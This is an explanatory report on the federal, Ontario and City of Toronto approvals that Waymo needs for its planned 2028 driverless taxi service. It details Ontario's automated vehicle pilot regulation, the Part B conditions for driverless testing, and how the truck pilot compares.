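# Government approvals for Waymo's planned driverless taxis in Toronto

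## What has Waymo announced for Toronto, and which governments have a say?

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs a taxi service in which passengers hail a car by app and ride with nobody in the driver's seat. On 16 October 2026, it announced that it would bring the service to Toronto, its first Canadian city. It hopes to carry its first riders there in 2028. People will initially drive the cars, to map the streets and then to supervise tests. The federal government, the province of Ontario and the City of Toronto each control part of what must happen before paying passengers can ride without a driver. Waymo has so far reported only a provincial permission for testing.

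Waymo already operates in the United States. *Waymo eyes Toronto launch in 2028. Here's what to know* (Casaletto, 2026) reports a fleet of about 4,000 vehicles, service in more than 15 cities and over 500,000 paid trips a week. Waymo uses the same driving system from city to city, combining cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and software. It calls this system the "Waymo Driver", an awkward name because so many of the rules depend on whether a human is in the driver's seat. Ontario's term, "automated driving system", is clearer.

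### The announcement and its phases

Waymo (2026) announced three steps for Toronto and gave a year only for the last, carrying riders. First, people would drive its cars manually, starting within days, to make high-definition maps. These maps record lanes, kerbs, signs and signals in detail, so that the driving system can later compare them with what its sensors detect. Waymo would then test the system with "trained autonomous specialists behind the wheel" to confirm that it copes with Toronto's driving conditions. *Waymo to map Toronto ahead of planned 2028 robotaxi launch* (Vorano, 2026) reports that the cars are all-electric Jaguar I-Pace SUVs, at least initially.

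Waymo did not mention government approvals in the English text of its post. In BNN Bloomberg's *Waymo to launch robotaxis in Toronto* (2026), the Canadian Press reported that Waymo said Ontario had cleared it to join the Automated Vehicle Pilot Program (the pilot). Ontario has allowed tests of automated vehicles on public roads under the pilot since 2016. Casaletto said the approval covered "manual driving and testing".

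Waymo needs permission even to drive its Jaguars around Toronto by hand, because the pilot's regulation, the Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 306/15*, applies to an automated vehicle whether or not its driving system is switched on. The pilot therefore covers cars with Waymo's system on board from their first day of mapping. Gatik, another Californian company, joined the pilot in Toronto before Waymo. It began rolling out 50 automated box trucks there for the grocer Loblaw in 2025, according to The Canadian Press.

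### What "first riders in 2028" commits Waymo to

Waymo wrote that it was laying the groundwork for a "fully autonomous ride-hailing service" in Toronto, "with the goal of welcoming our first riders in 2028". Journalists differed on what this promised. Vorano wrote of a "driverless" service in 2028, and the Canadian Press of "first passengers". McGrath (2026), in *Waymo is coming to Toronto. Can the city learn from past mistakes?*, an analysis for Ontario's public broadcaster TVO, wrote of "paid service starting in 2028". McLauchlan (2026), in *Waymo to begin robotaxi pilot in Toronto*, reported that Waymo aims to serve riders autonomously that year and that humans will stay behind the wheel until at least then.

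The Canadian Press version is closest to what Waymo wrote. "Driverless" fairly describes the service Waymo wants to build, since the company uses "fully autonomous" elsewhere for cars with no human driver. But 2028 is only Waymo's goal for carrying its first riders, not a promised date for the finished service. Those riders could be employees or invited guests, and a specialist could still be sitting in front of them. They could also travel free, since Waymo doesn't mention a fare.

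Waymo was more explicit about its plans for London. Waymo (2025) wrote that it intended to offer rides there "with no human behind the wheel" in 2026, and acknowledged that it still needed permissions for a commercial service. The English text of the Toronto post has no equivalent of either statement. The difference may only be in the drafting, but it makes the Toronto commitment less definite.

Waymo has not said that humans will stay at the wheel until 2028, and its practice in American cities suggests otherwise. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) describes removing the driver in Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando ahead of opening to riders the following year. If Waymo does the same in Toronto, cars with empty driver's seats would be on the streets, possibly in 2027, before the public can ride in them. Waymo would then need Ontario's permission for driverless testing well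 before it needs anyone's permission to sell rides.

### Element's role, and what Waymo has left open

Toronto-based Element Fleet Management will look after the cars. Waymo described the job as "end-to-end fleet management services", and Vorano said it includes maintenance and customer service. The two companies and their partners expect to invest in hundreds of jobs over time, including some for people who drive the cars during testing.

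The approval for the tests, and the duties to Ontario that come with it, stay with Waymo rather than Element. According to the Ontario Ministry of Transportation's *Automated Vehicle Pilot Program*, the province's guide to the scheme, an applicant must own the vehicles and must also have either manufactured them as automated vehicles or converted them. A maintenance contractor neither manufactures nor converts them.

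Waymo has not announced how many cars it will bring, which parts of the city it will serve, what a ride will cost or when it will remove the human driver. McGrath estimates that there will be at least scores of vehicles, mostly in the congested downtown core. For now, Waymo is collecting names through a form on its Toronto web page. The form asks for a postal code and includes an option for people who want to help bring the service to their city, which suggests that the company expects to need some public support.

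By early November, residents had begun to see Waymo's cars on Toronto streets and to raise safety concerns, according to MobileSyrup's *Waymo cars already appearing on Toronto streets despite worries* (2026). Two weeks later, *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey* (Wilson, 2026) reported a poll in which Torontonians accepted testing only with a human driver at the wheel.

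### Levels of automation, and who is watching the car

Engineers grade driving automation from 0 to 5 on a scale published by SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry. Ontario wrote the scale into its pilot regulation. Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most for Toronto, and they differ in how much a person must still do.

- Level 2, partial automation: the system steers and controls speed, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time. General Motors' Super Cruise works like this. It lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways while a camera checks that they are looking ahead.
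- Level 3, conditional automation: the system does all the driving in certain conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over when the car asks. Mercedes-Benz introduced an example, Drive Pilot, in Germany in 2022 for slow motorway traffic.
- Level 4, high automation: the system does all the driving within set limits and can bring the car to a safe state by itself if something goes wrong. Waymo's taxis are the standard example.

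Engineers call the limits in the Level 4 definition the operational design domain. They are the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system can work as designed. Ontario's application form has "operational design parameters" for the same thing. A Level 4 car that handles Phoenix in July may have a domain that excludes a Toronto snowstorm, and it would still be a Level 4 car. (Level 5 means no such limits at all.)

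An automation level describes what the system can do, not who is in the car on a given day. A Jaguar that someone steers by hand down Queen Street to make a map has the same Level 4 equipment as one that carries a passenger in Los Angeles with no one else inside. Ontario therefore also needs to distinguish cars by who is in them.

A test driver sits in the driver's seat, holds the right licence, watches the road and the system, and can take over at any moment. Under Ontario's regulation, that person counts as the driver even while the system steers. A remote operator works from outside the car. When nobody is in the driver's seat, the Ontario Ministry of Transportation still requires the company to be able to monitor the vehicle, control it if required and bring it to a safe stop. The ministry calls this driverless testing, though a human remains responsible for oversight.

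Ontario has a separate pilot for automated commercial trucks, with more specific rules on human oversight. The Ontario Ministry of Transportation's *Automated commercial motor vehicle pilot program conditions* require an assistant to oversee the truck during driverless tests, either from inside it or from elsewhere in the province. The Ontario pilot that covers Waymo's cars does not allow them to operate without human oversight, meaning with nobody following their progress or able to stop them remotely, whether or not they carry passengers.

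### Who regulates what

Three levels of government share the regulation of driverless taxis in Toronto. Roughly, the federal government regulates the vehicle, Ontario regulates the driving and the city regulates the taxi business.

| Government | What it controls | What Waymo needs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, through Transport Canada | Safety standards for new and imported vehicles | Cars that meet the Motor Vehicle Safety Act, or an exemption |
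| Ontario, through the Ministry of Transportation and the Registrar of Motor Vehicles | Driver licensing, the rules of the road, minimum insurance, and tests of automated vehicles | Approval to test, and a further approval to test without a driver |
| City of Toronto | Licences for taxis and ride-hailing companies, and the city's own streets | A vehicle-for-hire licence, and compliance with local parking and traffic by-laws |

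The split was straightforward when every car had a human driver, because Ottawa could regulate the vehicle and Ontario could license the driver. A driving system is equipment on a vehicle, but it also does the job of a licensed driver. Ontario has dealt with this by holding the company responsible. The Registrar, the official who approves tests, can attach conditions to an approval, refuse one if not satisfied that the testing will be safe, and revoke it later.

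Toronto has less say. A company that plans driverless tests has to inform the municipalities where it will run them, but the Ontario Ministry of Transportation does not list municipal consent among its conditions. McGrath thought the city council had little control over the arrival of automated cars, because the provincial government broadly favours them. He suggested that the council might use its power to license ride-hailing to cap the number of cars downtown at busy hours or to charge for them. He also warned that the province might override such rules, as it has with bike lanes and speed enforcement.

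Even so, Waymo evidently thinks the city matters. Its lobbyists registered at City Hall on 6 November 2025 (blogTO, *Waymo self-driving taxis could be coming to Toronto*, 2025), almost a year before the announcement. McLauchlan, citing the *Toronto Star*, said the lobbying concerned by-laws and regulations on autonomous driving.

### The approvals, in order

Waymo would meet the requirements in roughly this order, though it could pursue some of them at the same time:

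1. Federal vehicle rules: each car must meet the Motor Vehicle Safety Act, or Transport Canada must exempt it.
2. Ontario approval to test with a driver in the seat: Waymo has this.
3. Ontario approval for driverless testing: Waymo must file a complete new application, even though it is already in the pilot.
4. Ontario consent for provincial highways: Waymo needs this in advance if its driverless tests will use roads such as Highway 401.
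5. A provincial rule that covers a 2028 service: the pilot allows only testing, and its regulation lapses on 13 October 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Ontario Clears Waymo for Toronto Robotaxi Testing Ahead of 2028 Goal* (2026).
6. A City of Toronto vehicle-for-hire licence: Waymo would in all likelihood need one before it charges for a ride.

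## What does Ontario's testing program allow Waymo to do now?

Under the pilot's standard terms, Waymo may drive its automated cars on Ontario's public roads, by hand or with the driving system in control, as long as a licensed person sits in the driver's seat and watches the road. Waymo needs further approval to remove that person, and it may use the cars only for testing. These terms come from the Government of Ontario's *Ontario Regulation 306/15* (2015) and the form that companies sign to join the pilot.

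Section 4 of the regulation bans anyone from driving an automated vehicle on a public road, or letting anyone else drive one, "except as permitted by this Regulation". Section 5 makes an exception for an owner who has the Registrar's approval and whose vehicle is on the road only for testing.

The ban excludes most driver-assistance technology that people can buy, including Level 2 systems such as Super Cruise. Since 2019, it has also excluded Level 3 cars that left the factory with that capability or were later upgraded to it by their original manufacturer. But every Level 4 car needs an approval, regardless of who built it or how good its record is elsewhere.

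### Mapping by hand and testing with the system on

Waymo also needs an approval to map streets with a person doing all the driving, because the car still carries Level 4 equipment. It could have made its maps without joining the pilot by putting cameras and lidar on an ordinary SUV with no driving system. It could perhaps also have argued that a Jaguar with the sensors fitted but no working driving software isn't yet an automated vehicle, but it has little reason to try now that it has an approval.

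The regulation doesn't define "testing", so it is unclear whether the word covers mapping, which is more preparation for a test than a test in itself. Casaletto reports that the approval covers manual driving as well as testing, which suggests that Ontario allows both under the pilot.

In practice, Waymo has nearly the same duties whether an employee or the driving system is steering. If an employee steering by hand scrapes a parked car on Dundas Street, Waymo has to report the collision to the Registrar, even though the driving system was not involved. If the car rolls through a stop sign while the system is steering, the employee still counts as the driver, and the ordinary rules of the road and their penalties apply.

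### Who may apply: the ownership rule

Section 7 offers two ways in, depending on how the car became automated. A company that built its vehicles as automated vehicles from the start can apply if it owns them and has the right standing under federal vehicle law. A company that converted ordinary vehicles can apply if:

- it owns them and did the conversion itself;
- it is a maker of automated vehicles, a technology company, a research institution or a maker of parts for driving systems;
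- the Registrar is satisfied that it has the expertise to convert vehicles properly.

Waymo's Jaguars qualify under the conversion route because Jaguar designed the I-Pace as an electric SUV for human drivers, and the self-driving sensors, computers and software were added later. Waymo is a technology company, and the Registrar has little reason to doubt its expertise, since it runs thousands of such cars in the United States.

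It is slightly less clear whether Waymo itself "converted" the vehicles. Waymo names Magna International, a Canadian car-parts company, as its manufacturing partner, but a Waymo blog post about a different model, the Ojai, refers to "our Mesa, AZ driver integration plant". The regulation doesn't define conversion. The more sensible reading is that the converter is the company that designs the system and directs its installation, even if a contractor does some of the work. On a very strict reading, the answer could depend on whose employees installed the equipment. Since Ontario admitted Waymo, the Registrar presumably either accepted the broader reading or found that Waymo does the work itself.

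Waymo must also own the cars, but it didn't say in its Toronto post who will hold title to them. The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International lists Element's work for Waymo as managing the vehicles over their working lives, charging, coordinating maintenance and helping the fleet run efficiently. Element could do all of that without owning the cars, but fleet managers often buy vehicles and lease them to their clients.

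A lease might not prevent approval. The regulation's definition of "owner" includes the operator, as defined in subsection 16(1) of the Highway Traffic Act, so Waymo could argue that it is the owner because it operates the cars. By the same reasoning, if Element took over the daily running of the fleet, it might acquire an owner's legal duties without being eligible for its own approval. It is uncertain how far this reasoning extends, because subsection 16(1) is part of the Act's rules for commercial vehicles such as trucks and buses, which do not clearly fit an SUV. The simplest arrangement, in which Waymo owns the cars and Element looks after them, avoids these questions. It is also the most likely, since a Waymo executive quoted by the magazine spoke of "Waymo's autonomous fleet".

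### How the Registrar decides, and can change course

A company applies to the pilot with the Ontario Ministry of Transportation's four-page *Automated Vehicle (AV) Pilot Application Form* (2023), in which it lists its vehicles, initials the conditions and certifies that it has tested the vehicle for safety on public roads. A false statement can lead to suspension from the pilot, a fine or imprisonment. The ministry's *Automated Vehicle (AV) Pilot Application Guide* (2023) asks applicants to allow 5 to 10 business days for a reply.

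That isn't long enough for officials to examine a driving system in any depth. Section 8 allows the Registrar to request more documents or a demonstration that the vehicle is "capable of being driven safely in Ontario", but doesn't require either. Section 9 gives the Registrar equally open-ended powers to refuse an application or attach conditions. Ontario can therefore scrutinise an application closely, but the standard procedure relies heavily on what the company declares about itself.

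The province has more power once testing starts. Under section 10 the Registrar may revoke an approval for several reasons:

- the application was false, inaccurate or missing something important;
- the company has broken a condition, or no longer meets the ownership rule;
- the testing has broken the regulation;
- the testing has been unsafe or unlawful, or will be.

The Registrar's opinion is enough to revoke Waymo's approval, and the regulation provides no warning period. Revocation could take every Waymo car in Toronto off the road. It takes effect the day an official delivers the notice by hand, or the next business day if the official emails it.

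### Duties inside the car

Under sections 12 and 13, the driver watching the automated system must have an easily accessible way to switch it on and off, and a way to take over all the driving if it fails. If the system detects a failure in itself, it must alert the driver safely. It must then require the driver to take over or, if the driver doesn't or can't, move the car out of traffic and stop.

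Drivers must monitor the car from the driver's seat at all times and carry a copy of the signed approval, which they must show to a police officer on demand. After a collision or traffic stop, they must also tell the officer that the car is an automated vehicle being tested.

The weak point is that the person monitoring the car may not pay attention. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the person hired to monitor it was looking away from the road. Ontario makes monitoring a legal duty, and under the ministry's guide operators must also understand the vehicles they drive. But neither the regulation nor the form requires a training course, a limit on shifts or a camera to check that the driver is alert. On the standard terms, Waymo can largely decide for itself how to train its specialists.

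Waymo must also insure each car for at least $5 million in liability, through an insurer licensed in Ontario. The minimum for an ordinary driver is $200,000. Because the cars are converted Jaguars, Waymo has to declare that its insurer knows the details of the conversion.

The standard terms contain no geographic limit for tests with a driver aboard. Only the part of the form on driverless testing requires a company to tell municipalities where it will test and to get the ministry's consent to use provincial highways. Unless the Registrar has added a restriction, a Waymo employee can take a Jaguar from a downtown side street onto Highway 401 with the system engaged.

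### What Waymo must report

The regulation and the ministry's form together create a fairly steady flow of information from the company to the province.

| What Waymo must provide | When |
|---|---|
| A written account of how it has dealt with cybersecurity risks | As part of joining the pilot |
| A list of its vehicles, with identification numbers and automation levels | Before testing |
| Notice that testing is starting or resuming | Beforehand |
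| Notice that testing has paused or stopped | As soon as possible |
| Changes to the information in its application | Within 10 days |
| Details of any collision involving one of its automated vehicles | Within 10 days |
| A report on its testing | Every year |
| A conversation with the ministry about progress | Every six months |

A collision report must identify the vehicles and people involved and give the location, the apparent cause, and the extent of any injury or damage. Even minor collisions require a report. This report goes to the Registrar and is in addition to the ordinary duty to report collisions to the police.

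The cybersecurity requirement is looser. A company must explain, in any format, the "actions, design choices and measures" it has taken against risks that could affect road safety, such as someone tampering with the car's software. The guide suggests that applicants consult Transport Canada's advice but sets no standard they must meet.

Waymo can also add a new model to its tests without applying again, by notifying the Registrar within 10 days, as long as the new vehicles also meet the ownership rule. This would matter if Waymo wanted to bring the Ojai to Toronto.

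Waymo must keep its records until three years after Ontario revokes the regulation, which means 13 October 2030 on the current timetable. Section 17 also lets the minister demand reports and records on any aspect of the testing. The form requires a yearly report even if the ministry doesn't ask for one.

### Disengagements

The annual report covers kilometres driven, hours tested, speeds, terrain, weather and "disengagements", in which the driving system stops driving during a trip and a person takes over. The system can start a disengagement, for example when the car is about to leave the conditions it was designed for. The driver can also start one, for example when the car is getting too close to a cyclist. Ontario asks only for unplanned disengagements, so switching the system off at the end of a scheduled run doesn't need to be reported.

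The number of disengagements per thousand kilometres is an unreliable safety score because it also depends on test conditions and on how readily drivers take over. A company that records ten on King Street in a February storm may well have a better system than one that records two on empty suburban roads in June, and its test is certainly more useful. Cautious drivers who take over at the first sign of doubt also raise the number, though they are the drivers you'd want. A company could lower its figure by telling its staff to wait a little longer before taking over.

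The Ontario Ministry of Transportation also asks about weather, terrain and speed, which gives it some way to interpret the count. Its officials can use the twice-yearly conversations to ask what happened in particular cases. The public has less information. The ministry says it uses the information for evaluation, research, comparison with conventional vehicles and policy changes, but it doesn't promise to publish companies' reports.

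### Who has used the pilot so far

Ontario opened the pilot on 1 January 2016, becoming the first Canadian jurisdiction to regulate such tests on public roads. At first, every vehicle needed a driver. On 1 January 2019, the province began to allow driverless tests and convoys of trucks that steer and brake together. It also stopped requiring approval for factory-built Level 3 cars.

Few organisations have joined the program. The Ontario Ministry of Transportation's *Automated Vehicles (AVs) in Ontario* (2025), a set of slides for a meeting of Canadian transport officials, lists 15 participants since 2016. Only three were active in June 2025: Gatik, the University of Waterloo and Magna. The ministry says many of the others had finished because they had met goals such as collecting data or demonstrating their technology.

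The 15 organisations are all the participants in the pilot. The slides don't give a figure for those with permission to remove the driver, and that number could be much smaller. This has already caused some confusion, as *A future of driverless rides draws closer* (Forster, 2026) linked to the slides and said Ontario had approved 15 organisations "to test driverless vehicles".

Two earlier automated vehicle projects in Ontario ended early. The province halted a trial of a self-driving shuttle bus in Durham Region, east of Toronto, after a crash injured the attendant on board, according to Tech Newsday's *Waymo eyes Canada as next market for robotaxi expansion*. Magna won approval in 2025 to test small automated delivery vehicles in Toronto, but blogTO reported that the project was over by October. As of 9 October 2026, Forster wrote, nobody could order a driverless ride anywhere in Canada.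 Waymo therefore has no Canadian example to follow as it tries to use the pilot as the first stage of a public taxi service.

### What is known of Waymo's own approval

The ministry does not appear to have published Waymo's approval, any conditions attached to it, or a statement about the decision. The news that Ontario had admitted Waymo to the program came from the company, in a Canadian Press report carried by BNN Bloomberg. The approval date is also unclear. BNN Bloomberg (2026) reported in April that Waymo had told the mayor's office it planned to apply, so the Registrar presumably signed the approval between then and the October announcement.

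The document probably looks like the application form, which has one space for the Registrar to approve ordinary testing and another to approve driverless testing as well. Waymo's plan to put specialists behind the wheel and Casaletto's description of the approval are both consistent with the Registrar having signed only the first space.

It is unclear whether the Registrar added conditions to Waymo's approval. This matters because section 9 would allow, for instance, a cap on the number of cars or a ban on testing near schools or in heavy snow. Every Waymo driver must carry a copy of the approval, so police can read it during a traffic stop, but the regulation gives residents no right to see it.

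They may learn more from City Hall. The ministry's approval of Magna's delivery vehicles is public partly because city staff reported it to a council committee in *Automated Vehicle Pilot Deployment in Toronto Under the Highway Traffic Act* (City of Toronto, 2025). Under the standard terms, though, Waymo doesn't have to tell the city where it is testing until it wants to remove the driver.

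## What must Waymo do before Ontario lets it remove the driver?

To test with nobody in the driver's seat, Waymo must reapply to the pilot and accept a page of extra conditions called Part B. It can meet most of these by making declarations and sending documents. Ontario must specifically approve only the application as a whole and tests on provincial highways, although the Registrar can demand much more from Waymo.

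The Registrar's approval for driverless testing also covers ordinary participation in the pilot, so Waymo could run some cars with specialists and others without them under that one approval. Waymo would have to destroy its old approval, according to the Ontario Ministry of Transportation's guide.

Ontario's stunt-driving rules forbid driving from anywhere but the driver's seat, so the province exempted Level 4 and 5 vehicles in its pilot from that rule when they operate without a driver.

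### Part B, item by item

The conditions in the Ontario Ministry of Transportation's form differ in what Waymo must supply and in what the ministry does with it.

| Item | What Waymo supplies | What the ministry does |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and effectiveness | A declaration based on earlier tests | Receives it |
| Operational design parameters | A declaration of the car's limits | Receives it |
| Ability to deal with traffic | Evidence such as video, or a live demonstration | Chooses whether to ask, then judges the result |
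| Direct oversight | A means of stopping the car safely, and a declaration of the fallback | Receives the declaration |
| Work zones and emergency services | A written plan | Receives it, as do the city, police and first responders |
| Test locations | Written notice to each municipality affected | Nothing; the notice goes to the municipality |
| Provincial highways | A written request | Must approve it before the tests |
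| Signs | Signs on the front and rear of the car | Sets the design |
| Liability | Waymo's acceptance, and an undertaking signed by an insurance executive | Receives both |

The Registrar could refuse the whole application over a poor answer to any of these items. But Part B sets no minimum standard for the answers, and it gives the ministry a separate decision only on the highways.

### What Waymo declares about its technology

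Waymo must declare that its technology is "safe and effective based on satisfactory results from prior testing". The form gives closed-course testing as an example, but it sets no minimum distance or maximum crash rate, and the results needn't come from Ontario. Waymo reports more than 450 million fully autonomous kilometres on public roads, so it could probably make this declaration today, although its system hasn't yet driven through a Toronto winter. The declaration gives the ministry Waymo's conclusion without the supporting argument that a safety case would contain.

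The penalties for a false statement include suspension of a driver's licence, which isn't much of a threat to a company and would hurt Waymo far less than losing the approval.

The second declaration covers the car's operational design parameters. Ontario provides no template, so Waymo could decide how much detail to give. A useful answer for Toronto would cover freezing rain, snow that hides lane markings, expressway speeds and streets with streetcars. *Ontario's Automated Vehicle Pilot Program*, an older Ontario Ministry of Transportation web page, warned that certain conditions might prevent driverless tests in bad weather, but the current form contains no such warning. Unless the Registrar adds a weather condition, Waymo will set its own weather limits.

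Waymo could start with cautious limits and widen them later, but it is unclear what Ontario would then require. If Waymo extended a fair-weather test to snow, it might only have to report the change within 10 days. But the change might instead count as a modified testing plan, for which the guide requires a new application, and Waymo would have to wait for an answer.

The ministry may also ask for "tangible evidence" that the car deals with traffic effectively and lawfully. A test video or an in-person demonstration would suffice. An official who rides along King Street for an hour could spot a system that brakes for shadows or passes a streetcar's open doors, but a fault that appears once in 100,000 kilometres will almost certainly not appear in a 20-kilometre ride. A video could also leave out failures, because Waymo would choose the clips. The ministry would learn more from complete records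 of Waymo's supervised tests in Toronto, which it has the power to request.

### Who watches the empty seat

Waymo must have a "direct oversight function" that can bring the car to a safe stop. The form's examples are a trained passenger with a switch that stops the vehicle and a remote link that lets someone outside control it. A trained employee in the passenger seat with such a switch would therefore meet the requirement, and the test would still count as driverless. This would be a sensible first stage for Waymo, though Ontario doesn't require it.

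Part B doesn't specify how many cars a remote operator may watch, how quickly they must respond or what training they need, and it doesn't require them to be in Canada. The Ontario Ministry of Transportation's requirement to monitor and control the car "if required" could mean constant supervision of one car or occasional help to dozens. A company would need to settle this with the ministry before hiring anyone.

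Waymo must also specify its "direct oversight function fallback", which most likely means what the car does when oversight fails. If the mobile connection drops while a Jaguar is in the middle lane of the Gardiner Expressway, nobody outside can tell it to stop, so the car has to find a safe place to stop on its own. Stopping in a live lane would be easy but dangerous. Part B doesn't say what counts as a safe stop, so a good official would ask Waymo where and how its cars would stop.

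### Police, roadworks and notice to the city

Before it tests without a driver, Waymo must send a written "work zone and law enforcement interaction plan" to the ministry, the clerk of each municipality, the police and other first responders. The plan must explain how the car reacts to construction zones and to police and emergency vehicles, and how it interacts with officers and construction workers on the road.

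In these situations, people override the normal rules. A police officer may wave traffic through a red light, or a worker with a sign may send cars into the oncoming lane. A human driver can lower the window and ask what to do. Firefighters who find an empty Waymo in front of a hydrant need to know whom to call and how to move it. Part B doesn't list these instructions, but a plan without them would be of little use to the people who receive it.

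None of the recipients has to approve the plan. If Toronto's fire chief thought it inadequate, the chief could complain to the ministry and hope that the Registrar delayed the approval or attached a condition.

Ontario does not specify how far in advance Waymo must give written notice of its test locations, so an email to the city clerk the day before testing would seem to comply.

Waymo must put signs reading "Self-driving vehicle" on the passenger side of the windshield and on the rear of the car, at its own expense. A copy of the signed approval must be visible inside the car, and the remote operator needs one too.

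### Full liability and the insurer's signature

Under Part B, the applicant or operator "accepts full liability" for accidents. A senior executive of the insurer with signing authority must also undertake that the policy will cover liability for injury, death or property damage from an accident during driverless testing, whether or not the operator or the technology is at fault.

This is unusual because liability insurers normally pay when the person they insure is legally responsible, and after a car crash that usually depends on who drove badly. With no driver, an injured person might spend years arguing over whether to blame the remote operator, the software, a sensor supplier or a mechanic. The undertaking is meant to spare them that. If a driverless Jaguar hit a cyclist on College Street because a brake part failed, then on the plainest reading Waymo's insurer would have to pay, even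 if the remote operator did nothing wrong and the driving system gave the right command. The insurer could then try to recover the money from the parts maker.

The regulation lets an injured person recover losses from the owner or lessee of a driverless vehicle, reduced according to that person's own share of the fault. If the cyclist had losses of $100,000 and was 30 per cent to blame, the claim would be worth about $70,000. If Element bought the cars and leased them to Waymo, both companies could face claims, as owner and lessee.

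The ministry's older web page described a narrower promise, in which companies accepted liability for at-fault collisions "caused by the technology". The current wording is better for injured people because they don't have to prove that the software caused the crash, which few of them could afford to do.

The insurance executive is the only outsider who has to sign any part of the application. Ontario doesn't require the insurer to examine the driving system before signing. But an insurer that has promised to pay regardless of fault has a strong reason to examine it closely, and may well ask harder questions than those on the form.

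### How much more the Registrar can ask

The guide's estimate of 5 to 10 business days also applies to driverless applications, since the ministry doesn't give a longer one for them. Such quick approval of Canada's first driverless taxi tests would be very surprising. The regulation doesn't require the Registrar to meet the estimate, and a lack of reply doesn't count as approval.

As with the first application, the Registrar may ask for more information. This could include Waymo's crash reports from Phoenix, a list of every time a specialist took over in Toronto, or the training records of its remote staff. The Registrar can also approve only part of what Waymo wants, such as daytime tests on streets with low speed limits. Waymo might finish the paperwork in a few weeks, but it can't know in advance how long the Registrar's questions will take.

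### A driverless trip from Union Station to Pearson airport

Suppose that in May 2027 Waymo has its driverless approval and wants to send a car from Union Station to Toronto Pearson International Airport. Under Ontario law almost any public road is a "highway", so the important word in Part B is "provincial". The usual route has four stretches:

1. Downtown streets belong to the city, and Waymo needs no separate approval from the ministry to use them.
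2. The Gardiner Expressway, west to Highway 427, also belongs to the city for now. Waymo needs no separate approval here either, even though this is a fast, busy expressway.
3. Highway 427, north towards the airport, is a provincial highway. Waymo must write to the ministry and get its approval before the trip.
4. The roads around the terminals come under the airport authority, which has its own rules for vehicles.

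The second stretch will soon belong to Ontario, which has agreed to take over both the Gardiner and the Don Valley Parkway, the expressway that runs north from downtown. The City of Toronto (2026) announced in June that ownership and responsibility would pass to the province in fall 2027. Later that month, the city manager asked the council in *Ontario-Toronto New Deal* (City of Toronto, 2026) to approve the terms in principle and let staff continue negotiating the details.

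Until then, the city remains in charge. The City of Toronto says it has been repairing Gardiner bridges as far west as Highway 427. CP24's *Gardiner on-ramp at Park Lawn Road reopens after bridge work* (2026) reports that the city reopened a ramp in late November after bridge replacement work. A driverless car on this route would need to cope with lane closures and ramps that shut for weeks, which the work-zone plan is supposed to cover.

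After the transfer, Waymo would presumably need the ministry's approval for both the Gardiner and Highway 427, or for both the Don Valley Parkway and Highway 401 if a trip took that route. But the pilot's regulation is also due to end in the fall, on 13 October 2027. If the transfer comes after that date, the current form will never apply to the Gardiner as a provincial road.

Because Pearson's terminals are in Mississauga, the trip would also require Waymo to notify the city clerks of both Toronto and Mississauga and send its interaction plan to the police in both cities. The Ontario Provincial Police, who patrol Highway 427, would need a copy too.

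If the ministry refused permission for Highway 427, Waymo could have a specialist take the wheel before the ramp. The car could also stay on municipal streets, which would need no highway approval but would slow the trip to the airport.

### What the truck pilot suggests about Ontario's thinking

Ontario wrote much stricter rules for the separate truck pilot it set up on 1 August 2025. That pilot covers vehicles over 4,500 kilograms, according to the law firm BLG's *Ontario's 10-Year Automated Commercial Vehicle Pilot Program Now Underway* (2025), so it doesn't apply to Waymo's Jaguars. Its legal basis is the Government of Ontario's *Ontario Regulation 161/25* (2025), and the ministry publishes detailed conditions alongside the regulation.

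| | Pilot for Waymo's cars | Truck pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Path to driverless tests | New application with Part B | Stages and performance milestones agreed with the ministry |
| Earlier tests with a driver | No minimum | 100,000 km in North America and two years in Ontario |
| Remote overseer | No set location or experience | In Ontario, with a commercial licence and three years' experience |
| Minimum liability insurance | $5 million | $10 million |
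| Role of municipalities | Receive notice | May recommend restrictions for the ministry to consider |
| Collision reports | Within 10 days | Within 24 hours |

The biggest difference is the custom testing framework. Under Ontario's truck conditions, a company first supplies data showing that its vehicle can operate safely in simulations, on test tracks or on private property. It then tests with a driver on lower-risk roads, and may have to avoid school zones, transit routes, bad weather, darkness and places with many cyclists or pedestrians. Once it has shown that it can operate safely there, it can move to harder conditions. When it removes the driver, it may have to start again on the easier roads. Much of downtown Toronto would count as higher risk by these criteria, so a taxi company under the same rules would have to start in an area with little demand for taxis.

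The truck conditions also cover the items in Part B more precisely. A company must name the streets, weather, times of day and days of the week for its tests. It must ask municipalities for comments and pass them on to the ministry. The overseer may signal the truck to stop or suggest a way around an obstacle, but may not routinely drive it remotely. After a collision in automated mode, the truck must stay off the road until the ministry allows it back. In return, companies can carry commercial freight during their tests.

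It's unclear how strictly Ontario will apply the two-year minimum. The conditions require it, but a table of examples in the same document says only that the ministry "could consider" two years and 100,000 kilometres.

Some of the extra caution is about trucks, because a loaded tractor-trailer takes longer to stop and does more damage than an SUV. That is a good reason for higher insurance, but it doesn't explain why the overseer must be in Ontario or why municipalities get a say. Those two rules suggest the ministry now wants more evidence and more local involvement than it did when it first allowed driverless tests in 2019.

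Yet Ontario hasn't extended this approach to cars. One week after the truck pilot began, the Ontario Ministry of Transportation abandoned changes to the older regulation that it had proposed in *Automated Vehicles Pilot Project* (2021). Public comments on those proposals dealt largely with expanding the pilot, manufacturers' licence plates and small utility vehicles, so we can infer little from the decision about whether officials were happy with Part B.

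The Registrar could impose truck-style stages on Waymo anyway, as conditions of its approval, without changing the law. Waymo could easily meet the distance requirement, since 20 cars that each drove 100 kilometres a day would cover 100,000 kilometres in 50 days. The two years in Ontario would be the main obstacle. Even if the Registrar counted from October 2026, when Waymo was only about to start mapping by hand, the company couldn't remove its drivers until October 2028.

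## Can Waymo carry paying passengers, and what happens when the pilot ends in 2027?

Ontario's pilot doesn't clearly allow Waymo to charge for rides. It also ends on 13 October 2027, and Waymo hopes to carry its first riders in 2028. The provincial cabinet has already extended the pilot for as long as the law permits, so Waymo needs new Ontario rules to launch in 2028. The province doesn't appear to have proposed any.

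### Is a paid ride a test?

Section 5 of Ontario's pilot regulation lets an approved company use its cars "only for testing purposes". The regulation doesn't define testing or mention fares.

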